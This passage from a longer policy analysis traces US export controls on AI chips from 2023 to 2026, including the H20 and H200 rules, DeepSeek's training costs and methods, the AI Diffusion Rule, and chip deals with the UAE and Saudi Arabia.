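Some Chinese companies had been buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), BIS therefore announced a worldwide license requirement for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). According to CSET, BIS had never before used the location of a buyer's headquarters to prevent circumvention.

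In CSET's examples, BIS would probably refuse a license to ship H100s to a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, but would probably approve one for a Saudi subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud. A German subsidiary of the Chinese company Tencent would also need a license, although an ordinary German buyer would not, and BIS would consider the application case by case.

BIS said it wanted to stop Chinese companies from setting up data centers abroad "to continue to train their AI models". But it regulated only who received the chips. Alibaba could not have H100s delivered to Saudi Arabia, but it could rent them there from OVHcloud or from an American cloud company. BIS knew of the gap and asked for public comments on cloud services. CSET thought BIS would probably take up the issue in the coming year.

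### Why the H20 stayed legal

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368. If its silicon area is the same as the H100's, as commonly quoted specifications indicate, its density is 2.9. Both figures are just under the limits for advance notice (2,400 and 3.2), so Nvidia could sell the chip without informing BIS. Unused silicon helps keep the density below the limit by adding to the chip's area.

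None of the new limits applied to memory or to the links between chips, so Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice the H800's. The H20 also had 96 gigabytes of memory and a higher memory bandwidth than the H100. BIS said it lowered the thresholds to catch chips "useful for training advanced AI", and the H20 was a poor substitute for the H100 in training.

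The H20 generates text up to a fifth faster than the H100 when no more than about 44 users share the chip. With more users the H100 is faster, and at 300 it generates 6.7 times as much text as the H20. The H20 reaches its limit with fewer users because it can do only about 74 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, an eighth of the H100's figure. About 37 users are enough to take up all of its computing capacity, compared with nearly 300 for the H100.

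This calculation leaves out the users' key-value caches. When they are included, agents' long sessions make the work depend more on memory, where the H20 is strong. But these sessions also add more text to read, and an H20 takes almost seven times as long as an H100 to process a new prompt or rebuild a lost cache. A company with old H800s could use them to read prompts and add H20s to write the answers. DeepSeek already used separate groups of chips for reading and writing, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*.

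Chinese companies could therefore still legally buy chips for running agents under the October 2023 rule. This ended in April 2025, when the US government began requiring a license for the H20 as well.

### December 2024: high-bandwidth memory

BIS first restricted memory on December 2, 2024. It required a license to ship China any memory stack with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimeter. A stack of the type used in the H100's generation delivers about 7, and every kind of high-bandwidth memory then in production exceeded the limit. The rule also applied to stacks made in South Korea, because they were made with American technology.

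BIS did not apply this limit to memory already packaged with a processor. Nvidia could keep selling H20s with 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, while Samsung needed a license to sell similar memory by itself. The rule therefore put pressure on Chinese chip designers such as Huawei, which needed separate stacks for their own processors, but did not make the H20 worse at running agents.

### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

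DeepSeek released its V3 model at the end of December 2024. It trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Chinese companies could legally buy until November 2023. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or 57 days on the full cluster. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a cost of $5.576 million, based on an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

That figure covers only the price of renting the chips for the final training run. The report excludes earlier research and test runs on the model's design and data. The figure also omits salaries and the cost of owning a cluster. At an illustrative price of $30,000 per chip, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, before buildings and networks. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs made up about 10 to 23 percent of research computing at three other companies. If DeepSeek was similar, its research computing for V3 would have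 cost roughly $25 million to $58 million. That is several times the figure reported in headlines, though still low by the standards of the leading American companies.

### How DeepSeek saved computing power

The mixture-of-experts design saved the most computation. In most of V3's layers, each token uses one expert shared by all tokens and eight chosen from 256 others. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training V3 takes 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, which uses all of its parameters for every token.

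If most tokens go to the same experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts are used. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus of overused experts and raises that of underused ones.

Compressed attention saves memory. In the standard design, a model stores a key and a value for each token in every one of its attention heads, the units that compare tokens with one another. V3 has 128 heads, and each key or value consists of 128 numbers, so every layer would have to store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token. DeepSeek trained the model to pack this information into 512 numbers, plus 64 that record the token's position. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, the cache takes up

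576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token

instead of about 4 million. Other developers had already reduced their caches, though by less, by having several heads share keys and values.

DeepSeek did most of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which save time but cover only a narrow range, so one unusually large value can force all the others to be rounded away. To prevent this, DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, of 128 for the data passing through the model and 128 × 128 for the parameters. The H800 also keeps too few digits when it adds up long sums, and in one test this caused an error of nearly 2 percent. DeepSeek's software therefore moves the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 products. DeepSeek kept the most sensitive steps, including attention, in 16 or 32 bits. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of a 16-bit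 run's.

The remaining methods dealt with the H800's slow links to other chips. DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens constantly had to travel between servers. Without countermeasures, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating. DeepSeek limited each token to experts in at most four servers. The software sent a token to each of those servers only once, over the slower network, and NVLink then distributed it to the right chips inside. A scheduling method called DualPipe let the chips work on one batch of tokens while another was in transit. This hid nearly all of the remaining delay, but DeepSeek had to reserve 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication.

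Only these last methods addressed a problem that the American rule had created or worsened. The others save computing power on any chip, and because DeepSeek published them, a company with ten times as many chips could use them too.

### R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek built it from V3 by reinforcement learning. In the first experiment, R1-Zero, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per training step, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. Simple programs checked the final answers. The model's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 in several further rounds, starting with a few thousand examples of clear reasoning.

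According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), all this took 147,000 chip-hours on 512 H800s, or $294,000 at the same rental rate. That is about 5 percent of what V3 needed. The total again excludes preparatory work, which DeepSeek did on A100s with a smaller model.

R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest reasoning models. It scored 79.8 percent on math problems from AIME, against 79.2 for o1, and 49.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, against 48.9 for o1. It was weaker on factual questions, scoring 30.1 percent on SimpleQA against 47.0 for o1. DeepSeek tested R1 itself but took o1's scores from OpenAI because it had trouble accessing o1 from China.

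These results do not establish that R1 was a good agent. DeepSeek ran the software test with a fixed procedure in which the model does not choose its own steps, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model was trained on little software engineering data.

### Had the controls failed?

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion. Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. To them, denying China the best chips no longer seemed to matter much, because a Chinese company with 2,048 second-rate chips had matched American companies that had far more.

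Others argued that the controls had not yet taken full effect. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that V3 was in line with the usual fall in training costs, and that Anthropic's own 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei has an interest in the argument, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and supports the controls, but comparing the two models' training costs is fairer than comparing the cost of DeepSeek's final run with an American company's whole budget.

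V3 is good evidence against the October 2022 rule. BIS had relied on slow links to make chips unsuitable for large training runs, and DeepSeek compensated for them with clever software and about 15 percent of each chip's processing units. The critics were right on this point, though BIS had reached much the same conclusion more than a year before V3 came out.

V3 is weak evidence of what the October 2023 rule did, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that the rule would have blocked. The same training would have taken about a year on 2,048 H20s, rather than 57 days, if the H20s had run at the same share of their peak speed. V3 fits CSET's 2023 prediction that Chinese companies would rely on stockpiled chips for a while, since a sales ban doesn't stop companies from using chips they already have.

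DeepSeek's staff also described chips as their main constraint. Liang Wenfeng, the company's founder, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was its problem and that money never had been. Zhao and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that DeepSeek's network design could connect 16,384 chips, but that the company installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints."

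This evidence is weaker than it looks. The figure of 16,384 is a theoretical maximum for the design, and DeepSeek may never have planned to buy that many. Zhao and colleagues also don't specify the regulation. The constraint could have been the supercomputer definition, which about 3,000 H800s in one place would meet through their 32-bit speed, rather than a shortage of chips. Still, Liang had little reason to invent the complaint, and a company that could easily buy better chips would be unlikely to have put so much work into the H800's links.

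The argument about timing has a weakness, because almost any result can be explained by saying that the controls have not yet had their effect. It needs a testable prediction, such as that Chinese models would fall further behind once American companies trained on much larger clusters of newer chips. Nobody could check that prediction in January 2025. More time would not have strengthened the limits on running models, because the H20 was legal and nothing in the rules then in force would have made it worse at inference.

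Both sides argued mostly about training, but DeepSeek soon needed almost as many chips to serve its users as it had used to train V3. On one day in late February 2025, V3 and R1 together ran on an average of about 1,800 H800s, compared with 2,048 for V3's training. At that rate, nine weeks of service would use as many chip-hours as training V3 did. Earlier that month, DeepSeek had stopped letting business customers add credit to their accounts, citing a shortage of server capacity. Because both models are open-weight, cloud companies in the United States and elsewhere could run them on their own chips, and several offered R1 within days of its release.

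## January 2025 to October 2026: access for countries other than the United States and China

In January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule extended the license requirement for AI chip exports to every country, specified which buyers were exempt, and left the rules for China unchanged. BIS had justified its earlier controls by arguing that even a few chips could help a hostile military. The new rule dealt with clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, which BIS wanted in the United States or in countries where it saw little risk of theft or resale.

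Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but on May 13 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule would have set a numerical limit on how much computing power each country could have.

### Who could have bought how many chips

Buyers in 18 countries could have continued to order AI chips without a license. Ten were members of the European Union: France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent also had to be in this group or in the United States. The buyer had to certify that it would not rent outsiders enough computing power to train a closed model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The remaining 17 members of the European Union, including Poland and Portugal, were not on the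 list, and neither were India, Israel, Singapore or Switzerland.

For countries that were neither on the list nor under an arms embargo, BIS set limits measured in total processing performance (TPP). The last column shows each limit divided by the H100's TPP of 15,832.

| Limit | Millions of TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per calendar year, without a license | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| One country, all licenses through 2027 | 790 | 49,900 |
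| The same, if its government gave security assurances | 1,580 | 99,800 |
| One approved local operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| The same operator, end of 2026 | 4,273 | 270,000 |
| The same operator, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

Once a country reached its cap, BIS would refuse further licenses. BIS explained in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that chips for approved operators did not count toward the cap. But an operator had to meet strict standards for the security of its buildings, staff, networks and suppliers. BIS set the operators' limits about 12 months behind the clusters it expected the best models to need.

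Companies from the United States and the 18 countries could get a broader approval to build data centers almost anywhere. They could place at most 25 percent of their computing power outside this group, with no more than 7 percent in any one country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A cloud company with the equivalent of 2 million H100s could place the equivalent of 140,000 in one country outside the group, nearly three times that country's basic cap. Many countries would therefore have had far more foreign-owned computing power than their own companies could buy under ordinary licenses.

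The rule also required a license from BIS to send abroad the parameters of a closed model (one whose developer has not published them) if its training took 10²⁶ operations or more. BIS would deny licenses by default for destinations outside the favored countries, reasoning that a thief who copied the parameters once could spread them everywhere. Companies from the favored countries could still store such models in most of the world if they met security conditions. The rule also covered models trained abroad on American chips, so an Indian company that had trained a closed model of this size on those chips would have needed American permission to put it on a server in Kenya.

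BIS exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open-weight model. It placed no new restriction on access through an API, which lets one company's software send requests to another company's model. A start-up in Nigeria could have built an agent on the best American model through an API, but could not have kept its own copy.

### A university, a start-up and a national project

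If a university in a capped country had bought 256 H100s, it would have used 15 percent of its yearly allowance and spent about $7.7 million, at an illustrative price of $30,000 per chip. At 40 percent of peak speed, those chips could train a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens in less than six days. The limit would hardly have mattered to the university, but the allowance applied only to direct purchases from the exporter, which might have been a problem because universities often buy through local dealers.

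A start-up with $51 million could have bought the full allowance of about 1,700 H100s in one year. That cluster could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pretraining in 57 days, but would need 4.7 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. By the earlier rough estimate for 750 chips, it could instead run coding agents for about 68,000 programmers. A start-up that mainly wanted to serve users could have done better by ordering H200s, whose faster memory did not count against the allowance. H20s did not count at all because they were below the rule's thresholds.

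Buying 20,000 H100s for a national project would have cost a government about $600 million and used 40 percent of its country's cap through 2027. Those chips could train a model with 10²⁶ operations in about five months. BIS said it wanted to leave these countries free to develop any model short of the frontier, and in early 2025 the cap would have allowed that. But by the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using about 34 times the computing power that an ordinary country could have licensed through 2027.

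### Objections and the decision not to enforce

Nvidia was the rule's most prominent opponent, according to Kharon, a company that researches trade risks. Nvidia had a commercial interest in opposing the rule, which limited its sales in most of the world. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that countries in the rule's second tier would turn to Chinese suppliers. The European Commission objected that the rule divided the EU's single market.

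BIS had defended the controls in the text of the rule. It said that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, and that a worldwide license requirement would let officials see who was buying and where. The caps would limit the damage if some buyers lied, and would give data center operators a reason to improve their security, because approved operators could have many more chips. BIS argued that most trade would continue undisturbed because of the yearly allowance and the exemptions for APIs and open-weight models.

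The warning about Chinese suppliers was weak in the short run because Chinese developers were short of chips in 2025. The objection to the list of countries was stronger. BIS said it had chosen countries that guard against resale and have industries likely to use AI in line with American interests, but those criteria do not obviously explain why it treated Spain and Portugal differently. The caps also depended on a forecast of how fast the leading clusters would grow, and BIS would have had to keep revising that forecast.

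The Trump administration agreed with the rule's critics. BIS argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS promised a replacement but did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026.

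In the meantime, BIS went back to enforcing the license requirement only for embargoed countries, most members of Groups D:1 and D:4, and companies with parents in China or another embargoed country. Buyers in India, Brazil, Poland or Switzerland could again order as many chips as they could pay for and Nvidia would supply. The Diffusion Rule had moved the older requirement for subsidiaries of Chinese companies into the section that BIS was no longer enforcing, so exporters asked whether it still applied. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026 that it did.

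### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia were in Group D:4 and still needed licenses, so their governments negotiated with Washington. In May 2025, President Trump attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati AI company G42 is building the campus and will operate it with American partners. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), only large American cloud companies and other approved providers may use the computing power, and the two governments will work together to check the customers.

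The agreement allowed the UAE up to 500,000 chips a year, but Nvidia's first licenses covered only data centers that American companies operate there and included no chips for G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. Microsoft already had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the country under earlier licenses. In September 2025 it received permission for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, supplied as newer GB300s. If Microsoft based these equivalents on 16-bit speed, the total is about 26,000 H100s. Microsoft uses the chips to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, so Emirati customers can run agents on nearby hardware, but American companies still control the models.

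The local companies had to wait for approval until November 19, 2025, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, were each allowed the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not specify them.

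These approvals were generous by the standards of the Diffusion Rule. By commonly quoted specifications, a GB300 chip has a TPP of about 60,000, so 35,000 of them total 2.1 billion. That is 2.7 times the basic cap for a whole country through 2027, and a third more than the rule would have allowed an approved operator at the end of 2025. However, the rule's published schedule would have let an approved operator reach the same level, without a presidential visit, by the second quarter of 2026.

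G42 says it needs far more than the 35,000 chips it has secured, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025). It intends the chips for large cloud companies, developers of AI agents, and users in energy and health care. The research firm TrendForce estimates that the campus's first 200 megawatts could power about 100,000 chips in 1,400 servers, according to The Times of Israel. At that rate, G42's 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts.

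It is unclear how many chips have arrived. In May 2026 the UAE's embassy in Washington announced the delivery of a first batch but gave no quantity, according to Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the first two buildings, with the planned 200 megawatts, were complete by early December.

In Saudi Arabia, Humain began serving customers on AMD's MI355X chips in August 2026, as TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports. In October it announced up to 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems, or about 27,000 chips by the estimate in EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). An unnamed American customer will take 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*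 (2026). If the chips are divided in proportion to power, about 11,000 remain for other customers.

### The UAE joins a favored group

On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE from Group D:4 to A:5, a group of close partners. BIS was not enforcing any license requirement on AI chips for most of those partners. But under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, chips for the UAE still need a license unless the recipient and all end users are on an approved list.

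The list contains the UAE's government agencies, including its armed forces, along with G42 and its subsidiary Core42. It also includes eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other companies can apply, and the Secretary of Commerce is supposed to decide within 30 days. State-owned corporations do not qualify automatically. An Emirati university that is not a government agency, or a start-up that wants its own cluster, needs either a license or a place on the list.

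G42's and Core42's approval expires on April 6, 2027. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again. BIS justified the favorable treatment by citing the UAE's export controls, its help against Iran and its investments of over $1 trillion in the United States. These reasons are specific to the UAE, and a country with less to offer could not easily get the same terms.

### Malaysia's permits

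On July 14, 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, needed a permit and had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The United States had been pressing Malaysia to stop chips from going on to China. Tom's Hardware reports that shipments of AI chips to Malaysia rose 366 percent at about the time enforcement against smuggling increased.

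The permit applies only when a chip leaves Malaysia, so a data center could keep its chips there and rent them to a Chinese company without one. The rule also did not limit how many chips Malaysian developers could buy. The United States did not require licenses for ordinary Malaysian buyers until November 2026, when it extended its requirements to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

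### Where the chips are and who owns them

In 2025, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, researchers at the University of Oxford, surveyed what nine large cloud companies offered for rent around the world. They found AI chips in only about 32 countries. American companies ran 87 of the sites, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6. The survey leaves out smaller cloud companies and clusters that companies keep for their own use, so it measures what an outside developer could rent from the main providers.

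The three researchers distinguish the country where a data center stands from the nationality of its owner and of its chip supplier. Each can give a different government power over the agents that run there. Brazil can regulate an American company's data center in São Paulo, but the United States can regulate the company and the supply of new chips.

The distribution is even more uneven when measured by computing power. In 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing power and China had 14 percent, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). The European Union had less than 5 percent, leaving well under a tenth for all other countries. Google alone held about a quarter of the world total. These estimates rely largely on publicly known projects and predate most of the chips for the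 Gulf.

A government can do a lot for local developers with a modest number of chips, as India's has. Its national AI program offers developers subsidized access to about 38,000 chips of various types. The program assigned 4,096 H100s to the start-up Sarvam, which trained models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters from scratch and released them in early 2026. At 40 percent of peak speed, 4,096 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pretraining in about 23 days. These chips are only 8 percent of what India could have licensed under the Diffusion Rule.

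Switzerland, another country outside the favored group, already had more than 10,000 chips about as powerful as the H100 in its Alps supercomputer. Swiss universities used up to 4,096 of them to train Apertus, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. Training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual formula, nearly twice as many as for DeepSeek-V3. Apertus is still the weaker model, so chips cannot explain the whole difference between developers.

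African and Latin American projects have worked with much less computing power. Cassava Technologies announced in 2025 that it would install 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and eventually 12,000 across five African countries. If the chips match the H100's performance, all 12,000 would amount to less than a quarter of the former cap for a single country. In Latin America, a group led by the Chilean research center CENIA built Latam-GPT by adapting Meta's open-weight Llama to regional texts. The group trained the model on Amazon's cloud because it had no suitable cluster of its own.

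### What licenses prevent and what they do not

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the value of a 100-megawatt AI data center over 12 years in ten countries. From May 2025 on, all of them except the UAE could buy American chips without a license. The UAE still had the highest value, mainly because its projects take only about 22 months from approval to running chips. The United States takes 24 months, the United Kingdom 34, South Korea 40 and Germany 42. American licensing cannot explain why Germany is slower than the United States, since neither faced a limit on chip purchases.

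The model values an American data center of this size at about $10 billion and estimates how much each of several setbacks would reduce that value.

| Setback | Loss in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| One year's delay | 550 |
| Electricity prices double | 441 |
| Typical state tax incentives end | 338 |
| Moderate tariff on servers | 172 |

Delays are expensive because a data center of this size can earn nearly $200 million a month at the start. The usual cause of delay is connecting to the electricity grid. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive in North America, and one major maker of gas turbines has sold its production through 2028. In India, a single long-distance power line typically takes 30 to 36 months, not counting any disputes over land. If India could build a year faster, it would move from fifth place to second. The order of the countries is more informative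 than the exact figures, which depend on many contestable assumptions, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge.

Europe is the clearest case of access limited by slow construction rather than by export controls. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its program for large AI clusters. A year later, construction had not begun on any of the clusters. By comparison, OpenAI's site in Texas received its first chips in June 2025 and was running about 100,000 by that December.

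A license requirement can still cause delay. After the May 2025 agreement, the UAE waited four months for Microsoft's license and six months for G42's. In the model, a three-month delay costs an American data center of 100 megawatts $178 million, so a license that arrives six months after the building is ready would cost several hundred million dollars. The wait costs much less if the building is not ready either. A country that is refused a license outright cannot make up for it with money or electricity. Among the countries discussed here, the risk of refusal was greatest for the Gulf states, whose access depended on good relations with Washington.

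Saudi Arabia now seems to expect electricity to be a harder problem than chips. In November 2026 Humain signed loans of up to $667 million with a state fund, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Less than half of the money will buy chips, for 25 megawatts of capacity. The larger part will pay for grid connections for up to 1 gigawatt, 40 times as much, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

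War is another risk in the Gulf. If fighting delayed projects by a year and raised building and insurance costs, the UAE would fall to sixth place in the model. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the UAE decided to replace its single Abu Dhabi campus with a network of smaller, protected sites after Iran named the campus as a target. The split will hinder pretraining large models more than running agents.

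In most of Africa and Latin America, buyers run out of money long before they would have reached any limit in the Diffusion Rule. TrendForce estimates that a 100-megawatt data center holds about 51,000 chips. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $1.5 billion, not including the building and the power supply.

### Building an agent without a large cluster

The quickest way for a developer in one of these countries to run an AI agent is to use a foreign company's model through its API. The developer needs no AI chips of their own and can use the best models on the market. They write the software that gives the model tools and instructions, and pay for each token. If the provider charges $3 per million new input tokens, $0.30 per million cached input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the 42-call coding session described earlier would cost about 82 cents, and 1,000 such sessions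 a day would cost about $820.

In return, the developer depends on the provider for everything that makes the agent work. The provider can raise prices, change the model, refuse a customer or leave a country, and it processes whatever data the agent reads. A government can also order the provider to stop its service. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that AI capabilities cannot be stockpiled, so a country that relies on remote access has no reserve if someone cuts it off. Domestic data centers help only partly if foreign companies own them, since those companies still control the models and updates.

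Running an open-weight model on rented chips removes part of this dependence. The developer can keep the parameters permanently, train the model further on local data and move it to another cloud company. DeepSeek-V3 fits on 16 H100s in two servers, which would cost $768 a day at $2 per chip-hour. At that price, renting would be cheaper than the API above about 940 sessions a day. The servers could run roughly 100 of the 42-call sessions at a time, or more than 4,000 a day even if each took half an hour. The comparison leaves out the cost of engineers to keep the servers running, and an API may offer stronger models than DeepSeek-V3, which is older.

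This developer still needs a cloud company with spare chips, and usually needs another company to release the next model. An open-weight model keeps working if its maker stops publishing new ones, but it gradually falls behind. Improving it through reinforcement learning takes many more chips than running it for a few customers. The Diffusion Rule would not have prevented a small company from doing any of this, because sixteen H100s would have been 1 percent of one buyer's yearly allowance.

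A developer can also train a small model locally. Lelapa AI, a South African company, did this with InkubaLM, a model with 0.4 billion parameters for five African languages. A university with 64 H100s could train a model 20 times as large, on a trillion tokens, in about three weeks. The trained model would run on a single chip, and no foreign company could withdraw it. The developer would depend on foreign suppliers only for replacement hardware and perhaps for training data, which many developers generate with larger models.

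Small models are much better suited to narrow tasks, such as translation or sorting documents, than to long agent work. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a 42-step task 66 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, that falls to 12 percent. Real agents correct some of their errors, but larger models tend to do this better too. A developer can limit the problem by giving the small model short, fixed procedures and sending difficult cases to a larger model through an API, but then depends on that API's provider for those cases.

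## April 2025 to November 2026: chip sales to China stopped, resumed and stopped again

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia directly that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia had designed the chip to stay just under the published performance limits, which the government left unchanged. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. No earlier US limit on processors had included memory bandwidth, which is very important for running agents.

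Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s earlier that quarter. It then recorded a loss of $4.5 billion on chips it could not sell and supplies it had agreed to buy. The H20 had few buyers outside China, since most other customers could order faster chips.

### The H20 returns to a reluctant market

The government reversed the decision three months later, as Becher explains in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August 2025 President Trump offered to allow the sales in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue, an arrangement that Fortune (2025) called unprecedented. Later that month Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the government expected this share but had not published a regulation requiring it. Fortune reported that Nvidia had sold no H20s to China in the quarter that had just ended.

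By then Chinese officials were discouraging purchases. On July 31 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20, and Nvidia denied that the chip contained any hidden means of access. In September, according to the Financial Times, the regulator told companies to stop buying another Nvidia product for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, roughly 1 percent of its H20 sales in the weeks before the April restriction. Even if all of those chips went to China, a 15 percent share for the US government would have been only $7.5 million.

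According to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), Beijing held back because officials feared that large numbers of American processors would hinder China's own chip industry, and because they considered the chips a possible cybersecurity risk.

In December 2025 Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which does 6.7 times as much arithmetic per second as the H20. The government's share rose to 25 percent, which it collects as a tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. It may use an import tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

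### What the January 2026 rule requires

On January 15, 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well under both limits. AMD's MI325X, BIS's other example, only just qualifies, with a commonly quoted TPP of about 20,900 and memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second.

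The rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so a new chip designed to fit under the limits, as the H800 and H20 were, would not qualify.

BIS also capped a chip's total exports to China and Macau at half of what American customers have received for use in the United States. BIS gives this limit in units in the rule's introduction and in TPP in the regulation, but the two give the same result for a single model. To export 600,000 H200s, Nvidia would need to have delivered 1.2 million to American customers. A chip made only for China has an allowance of zero, so few if any H20s can be exported under the rule, even though the H20 is much weaker than the H200. Past sales count, so the allowance does not shrink when American customers move on to newer chips.

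The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any American order for advanced chips, and that it is not using factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. These conditions are hard to meet during a general chip shortage. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in August 2026 that "unconstrained growth would be a lot higher", according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). If factory capacity was one of the constraints, making new H200s for China used capacity that Nvidia could have used for American orders, though selling H200s it had already made did not.

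Before each shipment, an independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale must test the chips there. The laboratory picks a sample from each batch and confirms that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed do not exceed the figures in the license application. This would reveal whether an exporter had understated a chip's performance, but not how the buyer will use the chip.

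For that, BIS relies mainly on information from the buyer. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer checks its customers. The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use, and that no military user or company on the Entity List will have remote access to them. If the buyer rents out computing power, the application must list any intended remote users who are located in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies are based there. A Chinese cloud company would therefore have to list its Chinese customers, which may be manageable if it has a few large ones but would be hard if it has thousands of small ones.

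A buyer that rents out computing power also may not transfer the parameters of a model trained on these chips to any user the license does not name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would prevent Alibaba from publishing an open-weight model trained on its licensed H200s. BIS does not mention open-weight models in the rule, so it is unclear whether it intended this.

The new policy left most routes to China under a presumption of denial, as these examples show.

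| Shipment | Review from January 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200 from the United States to a company in Shenzhen | Case by case |
| H200 directly from Taiwan to the same company | Presumption of denial |
| H200 from the United States to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore | Presumption of denial |
| H200 from the United States to Russia | Presumption of denial |
| B200 from the United States to Shenzhen | Presumption of denial |

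A Chinese developer therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shenzhen than for one in Singapore. BIS gave no reason for the difference.

### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

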